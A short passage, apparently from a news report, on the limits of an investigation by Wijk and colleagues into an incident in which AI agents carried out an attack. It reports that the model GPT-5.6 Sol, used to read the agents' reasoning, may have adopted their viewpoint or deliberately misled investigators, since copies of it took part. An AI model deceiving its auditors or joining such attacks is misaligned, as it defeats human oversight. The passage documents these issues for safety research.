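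The evidence about motives is also limited, because it comes mostly from what agents wrote in their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. They found that Sol made errors and often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so their account of the agents' motives may be too charitable. They also couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them, since copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

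Wijk and colleagues also could not run the research model that most of the attacking agents ran on, so they couldn't repeat any of the incident under different conditions. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log such incidents and to investigate what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across the major AI companies.
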